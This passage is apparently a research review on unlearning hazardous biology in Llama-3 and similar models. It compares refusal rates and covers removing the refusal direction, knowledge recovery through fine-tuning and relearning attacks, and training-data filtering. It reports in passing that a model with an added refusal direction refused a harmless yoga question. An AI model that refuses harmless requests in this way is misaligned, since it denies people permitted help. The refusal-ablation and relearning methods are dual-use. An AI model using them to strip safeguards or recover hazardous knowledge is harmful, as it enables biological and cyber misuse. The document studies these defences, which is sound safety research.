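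A refusal avoids that claim and shows the owner that asking again is pointless. But if it accuses her of planning a burglary, it is wrong about her, and a model that has learned to refuse a whole subject has no basis for the accusation. "I can't help with opening Pellin padlocks" would be accurate for both the owner and the burglar, because it gives a limit on the subject as the reason and makes no claim about their intentions.

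## Six unlearned Llama-3 models tested for refusal and for recovered knowledge

Developers will want a model that has unlearned hazardous biology to still refuse other harmful requests, such as those for help with fraud, hacking and bombs. Unlearned models seem to vary a lot in whether they do. In August 2026, a researcher working on a short training project tested six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, on general harmful requests. One version refused as reliably as the original, another refused nothing, and several wrote such broken text that their refusals were hard to measure. The researcher also tried to recover the lost biology knowledge, so refusal and recovery can be compared in the same models.

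### The six models

All six models had unlearned the WMDP biology material. Four of them came from RMU, NPO, IDK+AP and GradDiff, a method that combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. The other two, ILU-RMU and NPO-ILU, add invariant LLM unlearning (ILU) to RMU and NPO. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, designed ILU to stop later fine-tuning from reversing the unlearning. It adds a penalty to the unlearning loss:

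L_ILU = L_unlearn + λ · (dℓ/dw)², evaluated at w = 1

Here ℓ is the ordinary training loss on some other dataset, such as school mathematics problems, and w is a number that multiplies the model's output. If the slope dℓ/dw is zero, slightly rescaling the output would not improve the model's performance on that dataset, so fine-tuning on it is less likely to change the weights. Although w is a crude substitute for billions of weights, Wang and colleagues report that ILU was on average 23% more robust than RMU across six fine-tuning tasks.

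### Finding the refusal direction

To remove a model's refusals, the researcher used a method from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, which covered 13 chat models, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The method runs a model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and compares the average activations:

r = average activation on harmful instructions − average activation on harmless instructions

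It does this at every layer and at each formatting token between the user's message and the reply, which produces many candidates. The method keeps the one that best prevents refusals when removed and best causes them when added, while changing little else.

Removing the refusal direction uses the same formula as removing RMU's junk direction, applied at every layer and token. The chat models had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions but refused far fewer after the removal. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful", so a model's refusal can cite a danger that isn't in the request.

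The method works only on a model that refuses in the first place. The researcher therefore tested each direction on harmful instructions from the public AdvBench collection that were not used to find it. As controls, they also removed random directions and a matched direction built in the same way.

### How often the models refused

| Version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AdvBench requests refused | After removing the refusal direction |
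|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | – |
| ILU-RMU | 98% | 0% |
| RMU | Fewer than the original | Only partly reduced |
| IDK+AP | 0% | No refusals to remove |
| GradDiff | Text too broken to interpret | Lower, but text too broken to interpret |
| NPO and NPO-ILU | Text too broken to measure | – |

The ILU-RMU result is good evidence that a model can lose most of its score on a hazardous subject and still refuse other harmful requests. But most AdvBench requests have nothing to do with the biology the model had unlearned. A request for help with identity theft contains no virology, so RMU probably does little to disrupt the response. The same model might still respond with gibberish to a request about a pathogen.

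The plain RMU model's lower refusal rate compared with the original is harder to explain, since RMU is supposed to leave the model's behavior on unrelated text unchanged. The study gives no figure for this model, so the drop could be small. The model with ILU may have done better for some other reason, because the two models came from different organizations, which may have trained them differently in other ways.

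Removing the refusal direction also had only a partial effect on the RMU model. One possible reason is that refusal involves more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a different direction for each. The directions for safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled those for requests a model is unable to carry out. Removing directions left other components of refusal in place. Another possibility is that the researcher's method found a poor direction in a model whose refusals were already weaker.

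### Removing refusals without restoring knowledge

ILU-RMU's WMDP score did not rise once the model stopped refusing. It should have risen if the model still had the biology knowledge and was only refusing to use it. The 95% confidence interval ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 percentage points, and the model scored about 39 points below the original's 73.2%. Refusal along this direction could therefore explain at most about 4% of the loss.

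The researcher also removed a different direction from ILU-RMU, estimated in the same way as Arditi and Chughtai's junk direction. This worked much better, raising the model's score from 34.3% to 57.9% and closing 61% of the gap.

Removing one direction eliminated the refusals but did not change the score, while removing another restored much of the score. This suggests that the two mechanisms are separate, though the result comes from only one model. If the second removal also changed how often the model refused, the mechanisms would overlap, but the study doesn't report whether it did.

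The multiple-choice format weakens the test further. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, gave the WMDP questions to two ordinary chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They asked each question both as an open question and with its four options and an instruction to output only a letter. Over ten attempts at each open question, Llama refused about 10% of the time. In the multiple-choice format it almost never refused, even on questions it usually refused when they were open, and it answered those questions correctly about as often as the rest.

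Llama's activations showed the same contrast. For the questions it usually refused, their cosine similarity with the refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12 in the open format and about 0.04 in the multiple-choice format, compared with about 0.03 for harmless prompts. Removing the refusal direction barely changed the probability of the correct letter. Qwen's results were in the same direction but much weaker.

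So even an ordinary model's multiple-choice answers hardly depend on its refusal direction. The result for ILU-RMU still shows that refusal didn't lower its score, but that was almost certain beforehand. The result doesn't show whether the model also had knowledge that refusal kept out of its written replies. To find out, a researcher could ask ILU-RMU, with and without the refusal direction, the open-ended questions that the original Llama usually refuses, and read the answers.

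### Recovery after training on school mathematics

The researcher also fine-tuned all six models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The table gives scores in percent. The gap is the difference between a model's biology score before fine-tuning and the original Llama's 73.2%.

| Model | WMDP biology | Share of the gap recovered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1 → 69.5 | 92 | 62.5 → 59.2 |
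| ILU-RMU | 34.0 → 57.8 | 61 | 65.3 → 59.4 |
| GradDiff | 26.4 → 54.1 | 59 | 24.9 → 54.7 |
| NPO | 26.8 → 49.3 | 48 | 54.6 → 52.8 |
| NPO-ILU | 27.2 → 44.3 | 37 | 54.7 → 57.1 |
| IDK+AP | 35.2 → 40.4 | 14 | 47.3 → 41.1 |

School mathematics doesn't teach virology, so the RMU model must have kept most of what it needed to answer the biology questions. Its MMLU score fell slightly, which rules out a general improvement as the explanation.

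GradDiff is different because its MMLU score rose from chance to 54.7%, so fine-tuning seems to have repaired a model that could hardly answer anything. Its biology answers must still have come largely from its weights, but the result doesn't show that GradDiff had hidden biology knowledge in particular.

ILU-RMU regained less than RMU, as its designers intended, but it still regained 24 points. The test may also have been too easy for it. Wang and colleagues suggest GSM8K as one of the datasets for the ILU penalty, and the study doesn't state which dataset was used for the tested model. If it was GSM8K, the model had already been trained to resist this kind of fine-tuning.

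The IDK+AP model recovered the least, and removing a direction also helped it little, raising its score from 34.9% to 42.1%. Its low MMLU score indicates general damage, which could also hold down its biology score, so these results don't show that IDK+AP erased the knowledge most thoroughly. In the study by Gu and colleagues, a different IDK+AP model kept nearly all of its WMDP score, so the method's effect probably depends heavily on how a developer applies it.

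The study doesn't report how often any of the models refused after fine-tuning, so we can't tell whether the RMU model, which had regained most of its biology score, would have refused a request for help with a biological attack, or whether the IDK+AP model started refusing again.

### What the models wrote when they chose correctly

A correct letter doesn't guarantee a sensible answer, so the researcher had the models write out their replies. This check mainly covered models whose scores had risen after a direction was removed. The researcher compared questions where the model's chosen answer had changed with questions it had answered correctly all along. Each figure is a percentage of the replies in its row.

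| Model and questions | Reasoning supports the correct answer | Correct choice, but the text doesn't support it | Contradictory or incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, answer changed | 40 | 23 | 37 |
| RMU, correct throughout | 63 | 0 | 37 |
| ILU-RMU, answer changed | 47 | 10 | 43 |
| ILU-RMU, correct throughout | 60 | 10 | 30 |

Only 40% to 47% of the changed answers had sound reasoning, but so did only 60% to 63% of the answers that were correct throughout, so unsound reasoning doesn't show that the recovery was illusory. For RMU, contradictory or incoherent replies were equally common in both groups, and more common than in the original Llama, where the rate was about 7%. Much of the bad reasoning therefore seems to come from damage that was there before the recovery.

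The sample was small. All the percentages are consistent with groups of 30 replies. With groups of that size, the true rate behind the 40% could easily be anywhere from 25% to 58%, so the difference between RMU and ILU-RMU would mean very little. The researcher found a similar pattern after fine-tuning, but that check was even smaller, and the person judging the replies knew which model had written each one.

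Removing a direction from the NPO model raised its biology score from 26.6% to 56.4%. The researcher tried 16 ways of choosing the direction and reported the best, which probably inflates the gain somewhat. The model wrote incoherent text in response to any prompt, so an attacker would get little from it despite its score, and it couldn't refuse requests intelligibly either.

### Recognizing harm without refusing

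The IDK+AP model's behavior may be more worrying. Its developer trained it to decline questions about hazardous biology, but it then complied with most AdvBench requests. It may have stopped detecting that they were harmful, or it may have detected the harm and complied anyway.

Both are possible because ordinary chat models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* examined harmful instructions that models had accepted and harmless ones that they had refused. Activations grouped by harmfulness at the last token of the user's instruction, and by whether the model would refuse at the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens. An accepted harmful instruction therefore resembled other harmful instructions at the first position and accepted harmless ones at the second. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions left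 the harmfulness signal largely unchanged.

This comparison is more convincing than the paper's main causal test, in which a push along the refusal direction left the model's answer about harm at "No". That test allowed only the answers "Certainly" and "No". When a commenter on an online summary asked what "refusal" meant in such a test, one of the researchers suggested that the refusal direction may work in a shallow way, by making the model produce words typical of refusals. "No" could well be such a word, in which case the push itself favored that answer, whatever the model's judgment was. The test still shows that the two directions have different effects, because pushing along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly".

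Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, tested how well harmful prompts could be separated from harmless ones in models whose refusal direction had been deleted from their weights. Separation was measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A direction fitted to 100 prompts of each kind reached an average of 0.982 across 12 small models. Deleting the refusal direction changed the figure by at most 0.003. Separation was almost as good in models with no chat training, so the signal can't depend entirely on learning to refuse.

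Collections of harmful and harmless prompts can also differ in style, which makes them easier to separate. The AdvBench prompts all ended with a full stop and most of the harmless ones didn't, so a program could have sorted them almost perfectly by punctuation. Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation and included harmless prompts that sound dangerous, which makes the result more credible. But deleting one direction is a much narrower change than unlearning, and most of the models were about a tenth the size of Llama-3-8B or smaller.

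An internal harmfulness signal may add little in a model that refuses well. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compared monitors that read such signals with the refusals of 15 models, and found that the monitors did no better at the same rate of false alarms. But any signal that remains in a model that never refuses would be much more useful, because there would be no refusals to rely on.

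The IDK+AP model might not have such a signal. *HARC* (2026) reports that jailbreaks suppress the harmfulness and refusal directions before a model starts to reply, so a model could fail to refuse because it lost either one. The six-model study measured only refusals. Researchers could read the activations at the end of each AdvBench request and ask the model whether the request could cause harm, which would help show which direction IDK+AP had lost.

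### Refusals from ignorance and from safety

Another clue to the IDK+AP result comes from *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which studies how models decline for different reasons. The researchers wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In each set, one prompt was unanswerable because it asked about something that doesn't exist, another was unsafe because it involved a real and sensitive target, and each of these had a counterpart that a model should answer. For example, all four prompts in a set might ask how to find a phone number, with only the person or organization changing.

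For refusals from ignorance and refusals for safety, they separately subtracted the activations for the answerable prompts from those for the refused ones. At the layer where the two resulting directions were most alike, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 in six models, and 0.79 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Unrelated directions usually have a similarity near zero, so the two kinds of refusal appear to have much in common.

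Son and colleagues also split each direction into a shared part and a part specific to its kind of refusal. The shared part had a length of 0.92 to 0.95, out of a total of 1. This sounds like further evidence, but it follows from the similarity. If two directions of length one have a cosine similarity s, the part of each that lies along their average direction has the length

√((1 + s) / 2)

which is 0.95 when s is 0.79.

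A classifier trained to detect safety refusals also identified refusals from ignorance with 80% to 86% accuracy. A classifier trained on refusals from ignorance identified safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, where guessing would get 50%. The stated reason for refusing seemed to emerge in the last few layers, where the activations began to favor words such as "illegal" and "privacy" for unsafe requests, and words about what is currently available for unanswerable ones. The researchers concluded that a model selects a refusal before it selects a reason.

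This could explain why LUNAR models could claim to lack information even after training had moved their activations toward those that harmful requests produce. If the reason for declining is determined late, the earlier shift might make the model decline without determining which reason it gives.

The overlap also suggests how IDK+AP might make a model stop refusing harmful requests. Its answer-preservation term penalizes the stock rejection on questions the model should still answer. If training reduced this penalty by weakening the shared signal everywhere outside biology, the model would also stop refusing general harmful requests. When Lim and colleagues subtracted a direction for ignorance from ordinary chat models, the models similarly answered most harmful prompts.

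This explanation may be wrong. The weak transfer from ignorance to safety suggests that training against one needn't affect the other much, and general damage to the model might have been enough to disrupt its refusals. Son and colleagues' prompts also concern things that never existed, and a model may treat a fact it has been trained to forget differently. A developer could test the explanation by training two IDK+AP models that differ only in whether the retain set includes refusals of harmful requests, as the circuit-breaker retain set did. If the explanation is right, the model trained with those examples should keep refusing AdvBench requests.

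## What knowledge recovered by fine-tuning shows about recognition

The RMU version of Llama-3 regained nearly all of its biology score after training on school mathematics, so unlearning must have left most of the knowledge in place. Recovery experiments measure knowledge, usually with multiple-choice questions, so this result alone does not show that the unlearned model could still recognize dangerous biology requests.

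### Training on some facts and testing on others

A score can rise after fine-tuning because the training uncovered hidden knowledge or because it taught the knowledge again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed an experiment to separate these explanations. They collected facts that no one could guess from one another and made a model unlearn all of them. Then they trained the model on a random four fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest.

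One dataset consists of twentieth-century events and their dates. Suppose a model has unlearned that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 and that *Pac-Man* came out in 1980. A researcher trains it on the fact about the king and then asks about *Pac-Man*. The first fact doesn't reveal the second, so if the model can now pick 1980, the date was probably in its weights all along. Because a model could guess the right answer to a single question with four choices, each test used 157 questions.

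Deeb and Roger also used MMLU questions from unrelated subjects and the 785 WMDP questions that remained after they filtered out overlapping ones. Working mainly with Llama-3-8B, they tested RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on a retain set, and training on wrong answers. They measured

recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining) / (original model's accuracy on them after the same retraining)

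The rate was above 88% for all three methods on all three sets, as long as unlearning had lowered the model's accuracy on material it was supposed to keep by no more than 5%. Retraining still brought back many of the dates even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on the retained material to 25%.

The recovery rate slightly overstates how much knowledge the retrained model regained because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 70% and the retrained one 62%, the rate would be 89%, but the retrained model would have regained 37 of the original's 45 points above guessing, or 82%, which is still most of the knowledge.

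As a control, Deeb and Roger invented people with random birth years. They trained a model that had never seen these people on four fifths of the birthdays, and it scored at most 31.2% on the rest, so the training itself taught it little or nothing about the remaining birthdays. The evidence that the WMDP questions are independent of each other comes from the filter and a manual check of similar pairs, but training on some may have helped slightly with others.

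They also built a model that was certain to contain hidden knowledge. They taught it the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on some of those birthdays raised accuracy on the rest to 83%. The test can therefore detect hidden knowledge.

Recovery was much weaker in the main experiment on birthdays, in which the model had also learned the birthdays through fine-tuning. The recovery rate was still high for RMU but was below 35% for the other two methods, not far above chance. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts superficially, in a way that later training easily reverses. If so, experiments on invented facts, such as LUNAR's fictional contracts, may make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for virology.

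### Fine-tuning on the forget set itself

Li and colleagues had already tried to reverse an early version of their own method. They used it to unlearn cybersecurity knowledge in Mistral-7B, the base model for Zephyr-7B, and then trained the model on the cybersecurity forget set until the loss stopped falling. The WMDP score recovered, and they concluded that RMU doesn't protect models whose weights are public.

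Recovering knowledge by fine-tuning matters a great deal for misuse, but it is weaker evidence that the knowledge had stayed in the weights, because the fine-tuning texts covered the subject of the test. *SHRED* (2026) checked whether the correct WMDP answers shared any long keyword with the forget sets. It found that 92.9% of the biology answers and 46.1% of the cybersecurity answers did, though many of these matches were coincidences.

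Even the lower figure leaves room for reteaching. If training taught the model every cybersecurity answer with a match and it guessed the others, it would score

0.461 + 0.539 × 0.25 ≈ 60%

which is well above the 44.0% that Zephyr-7B scored before unlearning. Reteaching on that scale is unlikely given the coincidental matches, but the overlap can't rule it out. Deeb and Roger's test of the published RMU version of Zephyr-7B is more convincing, because most of the lost accuracy came back on questions they had held out.

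Later papers sometimes blur this distinction. Tian and Zhou warn in *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation* that small amounts of unrelated, safe data can undo unlearning, but in their experiments they retrained models on examples from the forget set. After very few of these examples, an RMU model's biology score rose back to 48.4%, compared with 64.6% for the original model. Their own method held up better. The experiments show how quickly RMU fails when the model is retrained on forget-set data, but they don't show whether unrelated data has the same effect.

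### Methods built to resist recovery

Several methods from 2026 keep WMDP accuracy low after retraining. The table gives accuracy in percent after unlearning and after retraining, with an older method from the same paper for comparison.

| Method | Model | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | Llama-3.1-8B | 26.7 → 49.8 | 28.7 → 54.6 |
| MCU, combined with CIR | Llama-3.1-8B | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 31.6 |
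| Gradient ascent | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 37.6 → 52.4 | 35.4 → 59.6 |
| FDCU | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 31.9 → 32.5 | 27.3 → 27.4 |
| NPO | Zephyr-7B | 26 → 51 | – |
| Model immunization | Zephyr-7B | 26 → 26 | – |

The MCU results come from Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, who used Deeb and Roger's split. They found that unlearning mostly moves activations along the few directions in which hazardous texts vary most, and that retraining quickly reverses these changes. In their simplified theory, the share of the change that retraining reverses along a direction is roughly

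1 − exp(−k · σ² · T)

where σ² is the variance of the activations along that direction, T is the length of the retraining and k is a constant. By the time retraining has reversed 90% of the change along one direction, it will have reversed only about 2% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

Minor component unlearning (MCU) therefore removes the dominant directions from an activation before computing the loss:

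P(h) = h − Σ (h · vᵢ) vᵢ

Here v₀ is the average activation on hazardous text, scaled to length one, and the other vᵢ are the directions of greatest variation around that average. For the two invented activations from earlier, (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 3), removing only their average direction leaves about (0.59, −0.41, −0.04) and (−0.59, 0.41, 0.04), which distinguish the two texts. RMU can eliminate most of its loss by shifting both activations equally, without changing their difference, whereas MCU targets that difference.

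MCU accounts for only part of the improvement. The version in the table also uses CIR, an earlier technique that removes widely shared directions from each weight update. Without either technique, the same base method went from 29.9% to 58.8% on biology after retraining. Adding only MCU barely changed the final score, while adding only CIR held it to 29.7%. The combined version scored 64.5% on MMLU, close to the original's 65.1%, so general damage to the model can't explain why its biology score stayed low.

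Li, Li and colleagues (2026) present FDCU in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*. They argue that ordinary unlearning leaves the knowledge in the model and changes weights that had nothing to do with the unwanted output so that they suppress it. To prevent this, they estimate each weight's contribution to the output and sharply limit changes to weights that didn't originally promote it. For knowledge removal, FDCU uses CIR's loss, and its scores after retraining were within a point of CIR's.

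The immunization results come from *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026). Like the FDCU paper, it retrained models on part of the forget set. The three papers used different tests, so each row can be compared only with the other row in its pair.

A score may also stay flat because the retraining procedure was poorly chosen. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) retrained models from many earlier methods under varied training settings. With TAR, a method designed to resist tampering, the biology score rose only from 29.0% to 30.7% under one setting but reached 61% to 64% under the others. RMU, ELM and NPO also passed 60% under at least one setting. This work predates MCU and FDCU, so it is unknown whether they would withstand the same range of settings.

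### From recovered knowledge to recognition

The argument that unlearned models still recognize hazards goes like this:

1. The model's knowledge returns after training on data that doesn't contain it.
2. The knowledge was therefore still in the weights.
3. Whatever the model needs to recognize the hazard was also still there.
4. The model could therefore still recognize the hazard after unlearning.

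There is good evidence that knowledge stays in the weights after RMU and similar methods. The inference that these models also recognize dangerous requests is much weaker. A regained multiple-choice score is also limited evidence of knowledge, because a model can regain the score without being able to explain its answers.

In the study of six Llama-3 models, fewer than half of the answers that changed when the researcher removed a direction came with sound written reasoning. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) used a language model to grade written answers to WMDP questions. In some of its examples, the unlearned model wrote nothing informative, while the retrained model's answer scored about as well as the original model's. In others, retraining didn't help. Usable knowledge therefore returns at least some of the time, but we can't tell how often from selected examples.

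Picking the right option may take less understanding than recognizing a danger. To notice the risk in a bare question about the Pellin's dial, a model has to connect the dial to opening the lock without a key, and then connect keyless opening to people who shouldn't be opening the lock. It could pick the right option without making either connection.

A recovered multiple-choice score also does not show whether the model would refuse dangerous questions. Epifantsev and colleagues found that models don't refuse in this format because they are instructed to reply with only a letter. They took 154 questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly with options but usually refused when open-ended, and measured the probability that its reply would begin with "I", as nearly all its refusals did. The probability was about 0.5 with the options alone and fell to about 0.05 when the instruction was added.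 If a model regained its refusals along with its knowledge, the standard test would almost certainly miss them.

### Knowledge the model can't use while reading

The most serious problem is that a model can have information in its weights without being able to use it while reading a request. Deeb and Roger point out that linear probes find little in the activations of RMU models, even though other methods can extract the knowledge. Dingeto likewise found that RMU models' activations no longer indicated which answer was right.

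A model recognizes a dangerous request as it reads it. If RMU's junk activations keep the later layers from using the knowledge about viruses in the weights to answer a question, they may also keep those layers from using it to recognize that the question is dangerous. Fine-tuning could then restore both abilities, and the recovered model's success at recognizing dangerous requests would be little evidence that the model could do so before fine-tuning.

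We don't say that an RMU model can answer virology questions just because it could after more training. By the same standard, if a model recognizes a hazard only after fine-tuning, unlearning seems to have taken that ability away, even if only temporarily. Recovery through fine-tuning therefore supports only the more modest conclusion that unlearning probably didn't destroy what recognition depends on.

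Recognition could still work in the unlearned model, for instance because RMU doesn't distort the model's activations on the words that come before the hazardous term. But evidence for that would have to come from the model's activations or answers before any fine-tuning.

### Recognizing danger without expertise

The claim that recognition depends on the unlearned knowledge is also doubtful when a request states a harmful aim, as the message about the shed does. Most people know that a request to spread smallpox is dangerous, though few could answer a WMDP question about the virus. A model could likewise recognize such requests even if unlearning had erased every technical fact, so recovering those facts by fine-tuning isn't evidence for or against recognition having survived.

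The subject of a request could also help a model recognize danger. The detector that triggers RMU's nonsense output might let the model make a crude judgment that a request is risky, though it would also flag a student's question about vaccines.

Recovery is more relevant when the danger lies in a technical detail, as in the question about the dial. If the fact about the dial was still in the weights, the model still had one thing it needs to see the risk. But recovering the date of *Pac-Man* shows only that the date was still there. Finding out whether the model could also tell which facts are dangerous requires a separate test.

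The original model might never have recognized the questions as dangerous. Llama-3.1-8B rarely refused WMDP questions, even without the answer options. It may have recognized danger in more questions than it refused, but that can't be determined from refusals alone. For any given question, a researcher has to establish that the original model recognized a hazard before asking whether that recognition survived.

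### Knowledge can return without refusals

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the training data are harmless. Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported this in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), and *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026) describes a more deliberate version. Fine-tuning that restores a model's knowledge of virology might therefore also remove its tendency to refuse virology requests.

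This makes a recovered model's behavior hard to interpret. If it now explains to the man at the shed how to open a Pellin, unlearning may have destroyed its ability to recognize the danger, or it may still recognize the danger but no longer refuse because of the fine-tuning.

For a developer, losing both safeguards is more worrying than losing either one alone. The original model had the knowledge but often refused clearly dangerous requests, while the unlearned model gave gibberish or wrong answers. A customer who fine-tunes the unlearned model for an ordinary purpose could end up with one that has the knowledge and doesn't refuse. Whether this happens with virology or hacking depends on how much of the knowledge and how much of the refusal behavior return, and recovery studies usually report only the knowledge.

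### When recovery fails

If fine-tuning doesn't restore a model's knowledge, it doesn't follow that the model can no longer recognize the hazard, partly because recovery can fail for several reasons. The argument that successful recovery shows the model can still recognize the hazard is also unsound.

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, retrained eleven unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and measured each one's average gain in biology and cybersecurity scores. The RMU version gained 27 points. Three versions that unlearning had badly damaged overall gained at most about one point. One of these was unlearned with gradient ascent, which had raised its perplexity on ordinary text (a measure of how poorly it predicts that text) roughly a thousandfold. Three others gained almost nothing because unlearning had hardly changed them, so they had no lost score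 to regain. A small gain is therefore evidence of erasure only if unlearning had lowered the score and the model still works.

Even a model that still works well after unlearning may retain knowledge that retraining fails to recover. Deeb and Roger note that if unlearning hid each fact in a separate part of the model, retraining on some facts might not uncover the others. The result also depends on the training data. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) tested models on fictitious biographies. Some models seemed robust when retrained only on the retain set, but most of the forgotten content returned when the training also included the forget set. The models probably relearned some of that content, so this experiment can't show how much knowledge they had kept.

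Even if a method such as MCU does erase the facts, the model could still recognize many hazards from a request's wording or subject. MCU might even make this more likely, because its loss ignores the average activation on hazardous text and acts mainly on differences between texts. A signal that a text is about dangerous viruses would plausibly be part of that average. This is speculative, since the average also includes whatever hazardous texts have in common with all other text, and Xiao and colleagues didn't test whether their models could judge danger.

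### Measuring refusal at all three stages

No published study seems to have measured refusals or judgments of danger on a WMDP subject before unlearning, after unlearning and after recovery. The closest work is in the second half of the FDCU paper, where Jiaqing Li and colleagues built a forget set from statements about things mentioned in harmful instructions. They then tested models on harmful requests from AdvBench and a similar collection, with jailbreak text added, and reported the percentage of replies that contained refusal words before and after retraining.

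| Version | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.9 → 54.8 | 79.6 → 70.7 | 67.4 → 56.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 79.6 → 57.7 | 86.9 → 78.6 | 84.3 → 62.8 |
| FDCU | 91.0 → 88.6 | 93.9 → 91.7 | 89.1 → 87.9 |

Unlearning raised refusal rates here, unlike in some of the six Llama-3 models. Retraining then lowered them, but it also lowered the refusal rates of the original models, which had not undergone unlearning. In Llama-3, the rate fell by 8.3 points in the model unlearned with gradient ascent and by 8.9 points in the original, so fine-tuning alone could explain the drop. In the two Qwen models, the rate fell more than twice as much after gradient ascent as in the original, which suggests that retraining also reversed some of the increase from unlearning.

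The paper describes the retraining data as harmless in one place and as part of the forget set in another, so these results don't show how training on harmless data affects the model. The refusal tests also included no harmless requests on the same subjects, so they can't show whether the model recognizes dangerous requests or refuses every request on those subjects. Because the researchers measured WMDP knowledge in separate experiments, the results don't show whether knowledge and refusals return together.

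A direct test wouldn't be very difficult. Researchers could start with the 154 questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually refuses but can answer, and pair each with a harmless question on the same subject. At each stage, they could record the model's written replies and activations, and ask it whether each question could cause harm. They would also need to fine-tune the original model in the same way, to see how many refusals it loses when there is no unlearning to reverse.

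If the model judged the pairs correctly right after unlearning, recognition would have survived. If it failed then but succeeded after fine-tuning restored its knowledge, that would suggest unlearning had blocked an ability still in the weights. If its knowledge returned but its judgment didn't, that would be evidence against the two depending on the same information, unless the original model also lost its judgment after fine-tuning.

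## Models that never learned the hazardous material

Developers can also filter hazardous texts out of the training data before training. A filtered model is a useful comparison because it should have little hazardous knowledge. If it recognizes a dangerous biology request, it must do so from the request's wording, general knowledge or later safety training. No published study seems to have tested this with hazardous biology, but several have run similar tests.

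### Filtering out hazardous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. To build a filter, they had a larger model pick out technical terms from the papers in the WMDP biology forget set, and kept 6,178 that were characteristic of those papers. The filter flagged any document with at least two of these terms.

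The strong filter removed every flagged document, or 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. The weak filter did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage a second program reviewed the flagged documents and removed only about half. The list of terms was deliberately broad. In a test that included ordinary web pages, it caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but fewer than half of the documents it flagged were hazardous. The filtered models probably missed a lot of harmless biology too, much as RMU models lose harmless virology.

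The table gives the percentage of WMDP biology questions each model answered correctly.

| Questions | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| Those that other models could answer from the options alone | 73.3 | 49.1 | 56.8 |
| The rest | 43.2 | 34.7 | 33.9 |

General ability hardly changed. The model with the weak filter scored 44.7% on MMLU, compared with 45.7% for the unfiltered model.

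The filtered models' score of 40% is weak evidence that they know a fair amount of hazardous biology, because WMDP answers can often be guessed from the options. Always choosing the longest option gives 46%. Three other models all picked the right answer to 405 of the questions without seeing the question. When O'Brien and colleagues hid the options and scored the wording of each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance.

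This changes how to interpret a score near 25%. RMU left Zephyr-7B at 31.2%, well below models that had seen hardly any of the material. The models differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that RMU disrupts educated guessing as well as knowledge. A model that never learned the material can still rule out an implausible option, which a model with scrambled activations may be unable to do. Circuit breaking, applied to the unfiltered model, showed a similar pattern. It lowered multiple-choice scores slightly more than filtering did, but filtering was slightly more effective when the options were hidden.

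### Retraining and information in the prompt

Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged, as expected if they had no hidden knowledge to uncover. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology papers, over ten times as much as existing defenses had withstood. O'Brien and colleagues point out that this is still not much training, because anyone able to train a model for that long could easily continue.

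They did not include RMU in this comparison, but Rathi and Radford (2026) did in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Rathi and Radford removed whole medical documents from some models' training data. For other models, they either replaced individual medical tokens with a placeholder or left the tokens visible without training the model to predict them. They then trained each model on medical papers until it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model did.

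At 1.8 billion weights, the model trained with placeholders needed 13 times as many tokens to catch up as the RMU model did, but the model trained without the medical documents needed only 1.5 times as many. Removing whole documents, as O'Brien and colleagues did, was therefore only modestly more durable than RMU in this test. But the test measured how well models predict medical text, not how many questions they can answer.

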